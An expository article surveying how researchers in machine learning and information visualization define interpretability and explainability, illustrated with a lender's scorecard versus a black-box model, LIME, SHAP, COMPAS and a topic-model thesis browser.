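# Interpretability and Explainability: What the Two Words Mean in Machine Learning and Information Visualization

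## What does it take to understand a machine-learning model?

Interpretability and explainability both refer to how well people can understand a machine-learning model. They matter because a computer works out the model from data, and the people who build it, use it or are affected by its results often cannot tell how it gets from the facts of a case to an answer. Hospitals, courts and lenders all use such models. Researchers disagree about what each word means, and even about whether the two words mean different things.

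### From examples to a black box

*The State of the Art in Integrating Machine Learning into Visual Analytics* (Endert, Ribarsky and colleagues, 2018) describes supervised learning as a process in which developers start from examples that pair an input with the right output, and use them to build a model that turns inputs into outputs. In lending, for instance, each example is a past borrower. The input is what the lender knew at the time, such as payment record, debts and income, and the output is whether the borrower repaid. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes well. The developers then test the model on borrowers they left out of the training. The finished model is a fixed calculation that takes the facts about a new applicant, called features, and returns a score or a probability.

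Training adjusts a model to fit the examples. It doesn't require that a person be able to follow the model's calculation unless the developers add that requirement.

A black box is a model whose route from input to output a person cannot follow, because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, names both causes. Deep neural networks, which pass their input through many layers of simple units, are black boxes because they are complex. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes networks with millions of parameters and many nonlinear steps. Publishing those parameters would do very little to make a network understandable, since a developer can print out all of them and still not understand it. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail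 and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, is a black box because its formula is secret. Rudin, judging by the tool's documentation, thinks people could understand it if its owner published the formula.

### One lender, two models

To illustrate the difference, suppose a lender looks at whether each applicant has missed payments and whether she has high debt. Its first model is a scorecard that gives 3 points for missed payments and 2 points for high debt, and the lender declines anyone with 4 points or more. Its second model is a black box that returns a risk of default, the probability that the applicant will fail to repay.

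| Applicant | Scorecard total | Black-box risk of default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0.10 |
| Missed payments only | 3 | 0.30 |
| High debt only | 2 | 0.20 |
| Both problems | 5 | 0.80 |

Suppose the lender will accept a risk of 0.30 but not one of 0.80. Then the two models lead to the same four decisions, and the lender refuses only the applicant with both problems.

That applicant can see from the scorecard alone that her two problems add 3 and 2 points, for a total of 5, which is over the limit. Clearing up either problem would bring her total down to 2 or 3, which is within the limit. Her age and address don't affect the result, since the card has no line for them. If the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened, she can see that correcting the record would reverse the decision. She does not learn from the card whether people with both problems actually default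 more often. Rudin likewise distinguishes understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works.

The black box gives her a risk of 0.80 and a refusal. Someone allowed to submit made-up applicants could recover the whole right-hand column, which shows that the two problems compound. Missed payments alone add 0.20 to the risk and high debt alone adds 0.10, but together they add 0.70. The scorecard cannot express this. Even with the whole column, though, that person could not see how the model computes the numbers. Outside a toy example, most of the column would stay hidden too, because with thirty yes-or-no features instead of two, the table would have more than a billion rows.

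### Building a model that people can read

One remedy is to use only models like the scorecard. An inherently interpretable model is simple or constrained enough that a person can follow its decision by reading the model. Medicine has used such scoring systems for decades. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) includes one that screens for sleep apnea: 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and 2 more at 40, minus 6 for being female. Patients who score above 1 should be tested. A 65-year-old woman of normal weight with hypertension scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she should be tested. Her doctor can calculate this without a computer and see that she would have scored −2 without the hypertension.

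A model that looks handmade may have been found by a computer searching for the best model with a penalty for length. If the penalty is 0.01 per rule, the search adds a rule only when it cuts the error on the training examples by at least one percentage point. Rudin describes a program of this type, CORELS, that produced three rules for predicting arrest within two years of release. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

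The usual reason for using a black box instead of three simple rules is accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, hold that more readable models are generally less accurate, and that simple models do only modestly on complex tasks. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth. They disagree partly because they look at different data. When each feature is meaningful on its own, as the lender's are, Rudin finds little difference between simple and complex models once the data are carefully prepared, and Mumuni and Mumuni grant that simple models are competitive on simpler problems. Neural networks have the advantage with images and sound, where a single pixel, for example, means nothing by itself. Rudin and colleagues reply that researchers have built networks with understandable intermediate steps without losing accuracy. That may be true, but following a few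 steps inside a network gives a much weaker understanding of the model than adding up a scorecard.

Even simple models can be hard to understand by reading them. A linear model is a weighted sum, like the scorecard but with finer weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. Mumuni and Mumuni describe a subtler problem, which is that when features move together, the weights no longer show how much each one contributes. The lender's card shows on a small scale how loosely data can determine a model's weights, since swapping the 3 and the 2 leaves all four decisions the same. An applicant who concludes that missed payments are the more serious fault is reading the card correctly but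 may be learning very little about credit.

### Explaining a model after the fact

The other remedy keeps the black-box model and adds a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

Feature attribution is the form of explanation that people meet most often in the lending case. It assigns a number to how much each input feature contributed to one prediction, measured against a reference input called a baseline. The model's output is 0.80 for the applicant with both problems and 0.10 for an applicant with neither, who is the natural baseline. The method therefore has to divide the difference of 0.70 between missed payments and high debt. Missed payments alone add 0.20 and high debt alone adds 0.10, so those parts are easy to assign. The other 0.40 appears only when both are present, and any method needs a rule of its own for splitting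 it.

A surrogate model is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box, either as a whole or only around one case. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, imitates it around one case. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the black box, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights are the explanation, so LIME uses a surrogate to produce a feature attribution. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

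Such explanations can expose faults that a model's accuracy does not reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that for one message the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

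*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling of altered copies as a source of uncertainty in LIME's results. A surrogate for a whole model can also become too complex to understand easily. Chatzimparmpas notes in *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that decision trees grow deep and rule lists grow long when they have to copy a complex model accurately.

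The more serious concern is an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a risk score may be worse off than one who sees no explanation. An explanation can also match the model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin imagines a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate model could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, even though the original model never used race.

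The lender would make the same mistake with its own two models if it handed out the scorecard as an explanation of the black box. The scorecard matches every decision the black box makes, but it always subtracts 2 points for high debt, while the black box adds 0.10 to the risk of someone who pays on time and 0.50 to the risk of someone who does not.

Rudin concludes that people should not rely on such explanations when the stakes are high. A perfectly faithful explanation would simply be the model, she argues, so every real one is wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misleads users in the other 10% of cases, and they don't know which cases those are. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, but they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is and to use it where it is good enough. Much then depends on whether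 users can tell where that is. LIME helps by estimating and reporting how well its weighted sum fits the black box near a given case, but a good fit to the outputs doesn't show that the explanation matches how the black box reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg also question the first remedy, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, because researchers had applied it to attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input, before later work cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the network's reasoning.

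### Why visualization researchers joined in

These explanations are usually visual. *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (2025) notes that popular explanation libraries, such as the feature-attribution tool SHAP, include charts as core components. The subject therefore belongs partly to information visualization, a research field with its own history.

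Information visualization is the study of interactive pictures of abstract data that help people think. *The Value of Information Visualization* quotes the best-known definition, from Card, Mackinlay and Shneiderman, in which the purpose is to "amplify cognition". Abstract data have no shape of their own. IEEE's *Information Visualization* gives financial time series and social networks as examples, and contrasts them with the fluid flows and molecules shown in scientific visualization. Visual analytics combines interactive pictures with automated analysis so that an analyst can reason with both. It began in security work. The US Department of Homeland Security chartered a centre in 2004 to help counter terrorist attacks, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Illuminating the Path* laid out the research agenda.

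Visualization researchers first used machine learning as a tool. Endert and colleagues give the example of someone comparing houses for sale. A slider that filters by price is easy to use. A system that places similar houses near each other on the screen relies on a model, and a user without the expertise may be unable to use the controls for that model's parameters. One response was to let people drag items around on the screen and have the system adjust the model to match. Long before neural networks became their main subject, designers of such tools had to consider how much of a model a user could understand.

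Then the models themselves became the data to visualize. Hohman and colleagues trace much of the interest in this to a technique by Zeiler and Fergus that projects what a network has learned back into pixels, so developers can see it and spot faults. Chatzimparmpas's online catalogue of papers that use visualization to increase trust in AI models has grown from 200 papers when it began in 2020 to 542. Of these, 345 deal mainly with neural networks, and 424 include practitioners or domain experts among their intended users.

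### One word, three answers

Everyone in this literature would agree that the lender's scorecard is interpretable, but they disagree about a black box that comes with a feature attribution. Rudin still considers it a black box and reserves "interpretable" for the scorecard. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count methods that work on any model from the outside as part of interpretable machine learning, which leaves room to call both models interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge finer distinctions but use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, as Mumuni and Mumuni do. So an applicant who hears that the lender's model is interpretable cannot know whether she could work through the refusal herself or would have to rely on a second model's explanation.

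## How have machine-learning researchers defined the two words?

Part of the disagreement comes from history, because the two words entered machine learning separately.

### Where the words came from

"Explainable" is the older term in artificial intelligence. Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, trace it to the mid-1970s, when researchers were building expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. They also quote a 2004 paper by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso on software for small-unit military tactics, in which explainable AI gives the user "an easily understood chain of reasoning" from an order to the resulting behaviour. Designers of a rule-based program only need to display the chain it already has, but a deep neural network performs millions of multiplications instead, so anyone who wants an explanation has to construct one.

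XAI, short for explainable artificial intelligence, is also the name of a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) quote D. Gunning's statement that the programme aims for machine-learning techniques that let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. They object that this aim leaves out other reasons for wanting to understand a model, such as fairness and the search for causes. DARPA's announcement of the programme included a graph showing more accurate models as less explainable. Rudin points out that the graph has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

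Rudin dates work on interpretable models to at least the early 1990s, although many of the papers don't have the word in their titles. By the mid-2010s interpretability had its own workshops, including one at the International Conference on Machine Learning for which Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found more than 20,000 publications related to the subject from the previous five years. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched a database of academic publications in December 2019 and found steady interest in interpretable models over the years, while interest in techniques for explaining AI models spread only from 2017. Rudin and colleagues complain that reviewers then mistook interpretability, the older field, for a part of explainable AI (XAI). They add that papers with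 "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow even for them.

### Interpretability as the wider term

Lipton noticed that researchers often called models interpretable without defining the term, and he concluded that it stands for several ideas. He sorted them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from a model after training. Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or its training procedure.

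A whole model is transparent if it has simulatability, meaning that a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The lender's scorecard passes because it takes one addition. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is limited enough to keep disagreement about the time allowed within a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to compute one prediction. A decision tree with a thousand endpoints may need only ten questions per applicant, so a rejected applicant could follow the decision in her own case without being able to understand the whole tree.

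A model's parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, a property called decomposability. On the lender's card, "3 points for missed payments" has an intuitive meaning. If the lender replaced "high debt" with an index built from forty account statistics, the sum would be just as short, but the card would no longer be decomposable. Lipton warns against trusting these intuitions too much. In a linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

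Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks. A model simple enough for a child to work through, such as the scorecard, can still fall short on this test. Swapping the scorecard's 3 and its 2 changes no decision, so a procedure that evaluates cards only by their decisions has at least two equally good solutions.

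A model can pass one test and fail another, so Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A large enough example of any of them is less transparent than a compact neural network. FICO, the credit-scoring company, gave interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a type of linear model. The model's features include the number of late payments, so it does well on decomposability, but whether a borrower could work through the whole calculation depends on how many features there are.

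Lipton includes post hoc accounts under interpretability partly by analogy with people. Nobody can inspect a loan officer's brain, and the way she makes a decision may differ from the way she later explains it. If people call her interpretable, it must be because of the reasons she gives. Lipton does not endorse relying on such accounts, however. He cites admissions decisions that officials attributed to qualities like "leadership", often hiding discrimination, and he warns that developers could train a model to produce equally plausible and misleading accounts.

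Doshi-Velez and Kim also include both kinds of account. They define interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it "in understandable terms to a human", and they concede that explanation is still hard to define formally. They focus instead on how to test explanations. The most demanding test measures whether an explanation helps its intended users, such as doctors making diagnoses, do their work better. In a simpler test, forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations to be tested the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or a post hoc account of it.

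The lender's two models differ in how well a reader can predict their outputs, which is what forward simulation tests. Anyone can work out from the scorecard that missed payments alone give 3 points and an approval. For the black box, suppose the attribution method splits the disputed 0.40 evenly, so that it assigns 0.40 to missed payments and 0.30 to high debt. Together these make up the full difference of 0.70 from the baseline of 0.10. A reader predicting the risk for someone with only missed payments would add 0.40 to the baseline and answer 0.50, but the black box returns 0.30. For someone with only high debt, she would answer 0.40, but the black box returns 0.20.

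An applicant with both problems who wants to know what would happen if she paid off her debt needs to know about a different case from her present one. The attribution can still be defended as an explanation of her present case alone, because Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish local interpretability, such as knowing why a lender rejected one application, from global interpretability, which is knowing the model's general patterns.

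Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, also make interpretability the wider term, but they do so by setting a higher standard for explainability. They call an explanation interpretable to the extent that it describes the inside of a system in terms the user understands, and complete to the extent that it describes the system's operation accurately, so that people can anticipate its behaviour in more situations. A perfectly complete explanation of a neural network is always available, because its owner can publish every parameter and operation. For ResNet, an image-classification network, that would be about 50 million parameters and 10 billion operations per image, too many for anyone to read.

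Gilpin and colleagues argue that interpretability alone is not enough. They count simplified imitations of a network, and pictures of what it focuses on, as progress in interpretability, but they reserve "explainability" for systems whose accounts are also complete and open to questions and audit. In their words, explainable models are interpretable by default, "but the reverse is not always true". The lender's attribution would be interpretable but far from complete, as the wrong predictions of 0.50 and 0.40 show. Gilpin and colleagues also consider it unethical to offer a simplified description to win trust when users cannot understand its limits.

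### Explainability as the wider term

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reverse this order. They define interpretability as a passive characteristic, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, which covers any action or procedure by which a model clarifies its internal functions. They consider explainability the broader concept because people can explain a model whatever its design, while interpretability has to come from the design. Their final definition adds the audience, describing an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

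Taken literally, "active" would exclude both of the lender's models, because the scorecard does nothing to clarify itself and a separate program produces the attribution. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can't mean it that strictly, since they count any way of reducing a model's complexity or simplifying its outputs as an XAI approach, and their survey of explainability includes models that people can read directly. They also don't keep to the passive sense of interpretability. Shortly after introducing it, they define the word as the ability to explain something, or give its meaning, in terms a person can understand. Explaining is an activity, and this definition is nearly the same as Doshi-Velez and Kim's.

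*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) likewise treats explainability as the more general concept, which covers interpretability or makes it possible. It also defines explainability relative to a person. A system is explainable to someone if that person can assign meaning to the details or reasons it produces about its functioning and outputs. By that standard, the scorecard could be explainable to a loan officer but not to an applicant who doesn't know what counts as high debt.

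### One concept or two separate ones

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the two words as synonyms. He adopts Biran and Cotton's definition of interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Explaining a decision is one way to provide that understanding, and making decisions that are inherently easier to understand is another. He distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how the system made it. For example, the lender could justify its refusal by saying, "People with both problems often default." Even if this were true, the applicant would still not know how the model reached 0.80.

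Miller draws on philosophy and psychology to define explanation more strictly than most machine-learning papers do. For him, an explanation answers a why-question, which contrasts what happened with something that did not. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not her neighbour, who also has high debt, the full answer is that she has missed payments and he has not. She doesn't need to know how much each feature contributed. Miller therefore separates causal attribution, which extracts and displays causes, from explanation, which selects the causes that answer the question. On this view, a list of contributions such as "0.40 and 0.30" is raw material for an explanation. He still equates interpretability with explainability, because his definition concerns the observer's understanding, whatever its source.

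Rudin distinguishes the two words by where the understanding comes from. She calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or is consistent with what people know about the subject. They might limit it to a few rules, for example, or require the predicted risk to rise with debt. She gives no all-purpose definition because she considers interpretability specific to a domain, and she allows a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. She uses "explainable machine learning" to mean building a second model to explain a black box.

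Rudin would prefer not to call that second model's output an explanation. She suggests "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and gives a case in which the word "explanation" may have misled people. The news organization ProPublica approximated the COMPAS risk scores with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS itself may not use race. In that case, it would resemble the arrest model she imagines to show how a surrogate can be unfaithful.

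*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) distinguishes the two with less criticism, treating them as alternative ways to achieve transparent AI. It objects to the phrase "interpretable machine learning technique" because the phrase often refers to a method for explaining models that are not interpretable.

### Six verdicts on one lender

The table applies the six main definitions to the lender's models. "Attribution" refers to the even split that gives 0.40 to missed payments and 0.30 to high debt.

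| Definition | Relation between the words | Scorecard | Black box alone | Black box with attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Interpretability is wider | Interpretable: simulatable and decomposable | Not interpretable | Interpretable only in the post hoc sense |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability is wider | Interpretable | Not interpretable | Depends on tests with people; fails forward simulation for other applicants |
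| Gilpin and colleagues | Interpretability is wider; explainability also needs completeness | Both | Neither | Interpretable but not explainable |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Explainability is wider | Both | Neither | Explainable but not interpretable |
| Miller | Synonyms | Both | Neither | Both, as far as the applicant understands the cause |
| Rudin | Separate | Interpretable | Neither | Explained but not interpretable |

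The definitions agree on the scorecard and on the black box without an attribution. They disagree on the black box with an attribution, which Gilpin and colleagues and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify in opposite ways. The two groups could agree on every fact about the attribution, including its errors, and still contradict each other when describing it. Gilpin and colleagues judge how good the explanation is, and find this one too incomplete, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues judge whether the model was readable before anyone explained it.

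### "Why" and "how" change places

Many people distinguish interpretability from explainability by saying that one is about why a model made a decision and the other is about how the model works, but they disagree on which is which.

Miller ties interpretability to the cause of a decision, or why it was made. *NEWRON* (2021), which proposes a new type of artificial neuron, similarly describes interpretability as a focus on cause and effect between input and output, and it uses explainability for the inner workings. *NEWRON* credits this division to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, but only the explainability half matches their account. They connect explainability with a model's internal functions, but they describe interpretability as the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, without singling out cause and effect.

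Practitioners tend to assign the words the other way. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on language-processing software, most in industry and the rest in universities. Ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals, regardless of any particular output. Ten tied explainability to the model's outputs, often to understanding why the model makes a prediction. Mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to work out the internal computations of a trained neural network, also uses "interpretability" in the first of these senses.

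Seven of the 15 said the two terms were interchangeable, and ten tied interpretability to a model's internals, so at least two did both. People can apparently consider the words interchangeable and still see a difference between them. The university researchers' definitions varied more than the practitioners', so knowing the literature better had not brought agreement.

Dhaini and colleagues recruited only 15 interviewees after contacting 94 experts, found some of them through existing contacts and a referral, and warn against generalizing from the percentages. The study is therefore better evidence that this usage exists than of how common it is. The usage does fit the tools the interviewees mentioned most often, SHAP and LIME, which account for a prediction without showing the model's internals.

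The reversal could cause trouble when the lender buys software. If it asks for "interpretability", a supplier who uses the word as most of the interviewees do would send documentation of the model's structure and parameters, while one who uses it as Miller does would send a reason for each refusal.

### Attempts at a standard vocabulary

Clinciu and Hastie collected dictionary entries and passages from the research literature for four terms and arranged the terms in a Venn diagram. Interpretability and explainability partly overlap within the broader terms, transparency and intelligibility, because some models are interpretable without any explanation. Clinciu and Hastie conclude that interpreting a model and explaining why it behaves as it does are "fundamentally different" activities. This distinction is hard to maintain, because two of the three dictionaries they quote use "explain" to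 define "interpret". The diagram also leaves out post hoc interpretation, the case that researchers disagree about most.

Another approach is to use fewer terms. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) uses "interpretability" to cover comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability. Doran and colleagues had distinguished interpretable models, whose workings must be visible, from comprehensible ones, which can be opaque. Markus and colleagues see no practical need for this distinction. However, it is close to the one between the scorecard and the black box with an attribution, so someone who drops Doran's terms needs another way to make that distinction.

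In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) tried to unify the terminology of the technical and social sciences. According to Computer Vision News (2022), they worked for months with philosophers, social scientists, ethicists and cognitive scientists, and a public roundtable on the taxonomy took place in April 2021. Graziani told the magazine that the words used by lawyers writing the European Union's AI Act and those used by technical researchers don't fit well together.

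None of these proposals has become the standard. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) still finds researchers using interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls interpretability ill-defined, but it uses Lipton's three kinds of transparency to classify the models it compares, and it limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can simulate them. Lipton's narrower terms have proved more useful than a definition of interpretability, probably because researchers can check whether a model meets them. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) similarly criticizes an earlier collection of definitions as difficult to put into operation because their reasoning is mostly qualitative.

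### Giving up the distinction, or using both

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) reports that some researchers consider the search for a definition futile or even counterproductive, while others continue to propose distinctions. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, treats the two words as equivalent. Researchers don't agree on the difference, so a review that distinguished between them would exclude relevant work merely because it used the other term.

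Treating the two words as synonyms is useful for searching the literature but less helpful for judging a particular model, because the scorecard and the black box with an attribution are different things whatever people call them. Researchers who use one word for both usually mark the difference in some other way. Miller lists inherently understandable decisions and explanations as separate routes to understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention the model itself and the post hoc account separately, even though they ask for tests that treat them alike. Lipton similarly asks anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean. A lender following his advice would call the scorecard "simulatable" and the attribution "post hoc", and the applicant would learn more from either term than from "interpretable".

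Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, distinguishes interpretability from explainability but denies that people must choose between them. He follows Rudin in defining interpretability as a person's capacity to understand a model's decision process by considering the model alone. He defines explainability as methods that present information the model does not show. He argues that researchers treat the two as substitutes, so they explain black boxes or build interpretable models but seldom explain the interpretable ones.

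People can check an explanation of a readable model against the model itself. An attribution for the lender's scorecard would give 3 points to missed payments and 2 to high debt, and the applicant could compare both numbers with the card. Leblanc notes that TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, sometimes assigns a share to a feature that has no influence on the prediction. If an attribution gave a share to the applicant's address, she would see that the card has no line for it. With the black box, she could only compare one explanation with another. Leblanc also expects explanations of simple models to be more accurate, because there is less to leave out.

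He argues that readable models need explanations too. His example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different when plotted but produce almost the same regression line. Someone who reads only the line can't tell which dataset it came from. Similarly, the scorecard doesn't show which past borrowers most influenced its points, or whether it refuses people from one neighbourhood more often than others, which it could do even though address is not among its features. Separate methods can calculate both.

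Rudin could accept most of this as good practice and still reject the label. She would call a count of refusals by neighbourhood a summary statistic, since it describes the model's results. Leblanc defines explainability so broadly that it includes fairness measures and the selection of features during training, so he can easily show that it adds something to a readable model. His claim that explanations of readable models are more trustworthy is more interesting, but he offers little evidence for it. He cites one finding, that methods for ranking features disagree less when there are fewer features, and leaves most of the testing to others. His proposal also requires a readable model that performs well enough to use. A lender with a dozen meaningful features may have one, but a hospital that classifies scans with a deep network may have to rely on explanations alone.

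## Do visualization researchers use the words differently?

Most of the definitions so far come from people who build or study artificial intelligence. Information visualization has its own conferences and journals, so its researchers could easily have defined the two words differently. The best evidence that they did is a paper about browsing doctoral theses.

### Reading data through a model

In *Interpretation and Trust*, Chuang, Ramage and colleagues (2012) drew on their experience of building the Stanford Dissertation Browser, a tool for exploring more than 9,000 PhD theses by subject similarity. No analyst can read that many theses, so she must rely on a model of them. One common kind is the topic model, which finds sets of words that recur together and treats each set as a topic. Chuang and colleagues define interpretation as how easily an analyst can draw inferences about the data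 "through the lens of a model abstraction". They define trust as the actual and perceived accuracy of those inferences.

Suppose a topic model has found one topic in which "gene", "protein" and "cell" are common, and another in which "price", "bid" and "auction" are common. It describes a thesis as 80% the first topic and 20% the second. To calculate how often a word should appear in the thesis, the model multiplies the word's frequency in each topic by that topic's share and adds the results. If "auction" makes up 3% of the economics topic and never occurs in the biology topic, its expected frequency is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006, or 6 words in every 1,000. An analyst doesn't need this arithmetic to infer from the two topics and their shares that the author applied auction theory to a problem in biology. Interpretation is good, in Chuang and colleagues' sense, if she can easily reach conclusions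 like this.

Her conclusions may still be wrong. "Cell" is also common in battery research, and a model could merge both uses into one topic. A thesis on battery cells would then appear close to biology on the screen, and she might infer that engineers and biologists were working together. Her inference would have high perceived accuracy but low actual accuracy. She could catch the mistake if the tool showed her which words connect the theses. After repeated redesigns, Chuang and colleagues arrived at a similarity measure based on "word-borrowing" between texts. An analyst can check a statement such as "this thesis borrows the word 'cell' from biology" more easily than a similarity score of 0.6.

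In this definition the analyst wants to understand the theses, and the model is only a means of doing so. Most machine-learning definitions concern the model itself, so the two approaches can lead to opposite judgments of the same model. Suppose an analyst at the lender wants to learn about past borrowers. From the black box's four risks she can see that missed payments and high debt compound, which the scorecard cannot express. If the black box fits the borrowers well, she has learned something important about them from a model whose calculation she cannot follow. Lipton, Rudin and Miller would all deny that the black box alone is interpretable, but by Chuang and colleagues' definition it serves interpretation better than the scorecard does.

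She would still need to count how many past borrowers with both problems defaulted, and to ask how the lender recorded their cases. Even a readable model can mislead people if the data behind it are wrong. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) reports on a questionnaire answered by 27 machine-learning experts and practitioners. One had worked with Parkinson's patients who wore wrist sensors. The researchers had trouble seeing what the patients were doing, and their model counted activities such as cutting grass as tremor. Someone who understood every step of that model could still draw false conclusions about a patient.

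Chatzimparmpas and colleagues consider Chuang and colleagues' definition of trust too narrow because it covers only users' expectations. This criticism is partly right, since the definition includes perceived accuracy, which is an expectation, but it also includes actual accuracy, which is not. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues prefer Lee and See's definition, in which trust is the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals in an uncertain situation where she is vulnerable. They then divide trust into five levels, from the raw data to users' expectations. Although they reject Chuang and colleagues' definition, they keep the interest in data, since two of their five levels concern it.

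The thesis browser may tell us little about visualization as a field. Chuang and colleagues may have put the data first because of the kind of model they studied rather than their field. They studied a topic model, which sorts texts, and people use such models mainly to learn about the texts. A refused applicant has a different need, because a model was used to decide her case. Chuang and colleagues also presented the paper at CHI, a human-computer interaction conference that includes many researchers from outside visualization.

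Machine-learning definitions can include this sense too. Lipton's post hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a trained model, which can include facts about the data. Not all visualization teachers put the data first, either. *CSE512 Text*, a set of slides from a University of Washington visualization course, notes that most pictures of text show the output of a language model, which here can be as simple as a word count. The slides connect interpretation with how well a picture conveys the model's properties, and trust with how well the model helps people reason about the text. Chuang and colleagues, by contrast, connect interpretation with reasoning about the data.

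### Borrowed definitions

When visualization researchers turned to deep neural networks, they took many of their definitions from other fields. In their survey, Hohman and colleagues group interpretability and explainability as the most common of four reasons for visualizing a network, alongside debugging, comparing models and teaching. They use both words for a general understanding of how a model makes decisions and what it has learned, and they complain that the lack of agreed definitions makes interpretations and explanations hard to classify.

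They draw on two works by AI researchers for more exact meanings. One is by Lipton, who points out that an explanation need not reveal the mechanism behind a prediction. The other is a tutorial by Montavon and colleagues, which defines "interpretation" and "explanation". An interpretation translates an abstract concept, such as a class the network predicts, into something a person can make sense of, such as an image. An explanation picks out the features of that image that contributed to one decision, for example by highlighting pixels. Both definitions concern the network. The discussion does not use Chuang and colleagues' definition, which was six years old by then.

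Hohman and colleagues note that both works come from the AI community, and they cite Miller as a corrective. Miller argues that much research relies on AI researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation, and that explanations will succeed only if they have a structure people accept. They also cite an essay by Offert, who wants to make interpretability more rigorous by first identifying where intuition hinders it. The visualization survey thus turned to philosophy, psychology and cognitive science for advice on how people understand things, rather than to a definition developed by visualization researchers.

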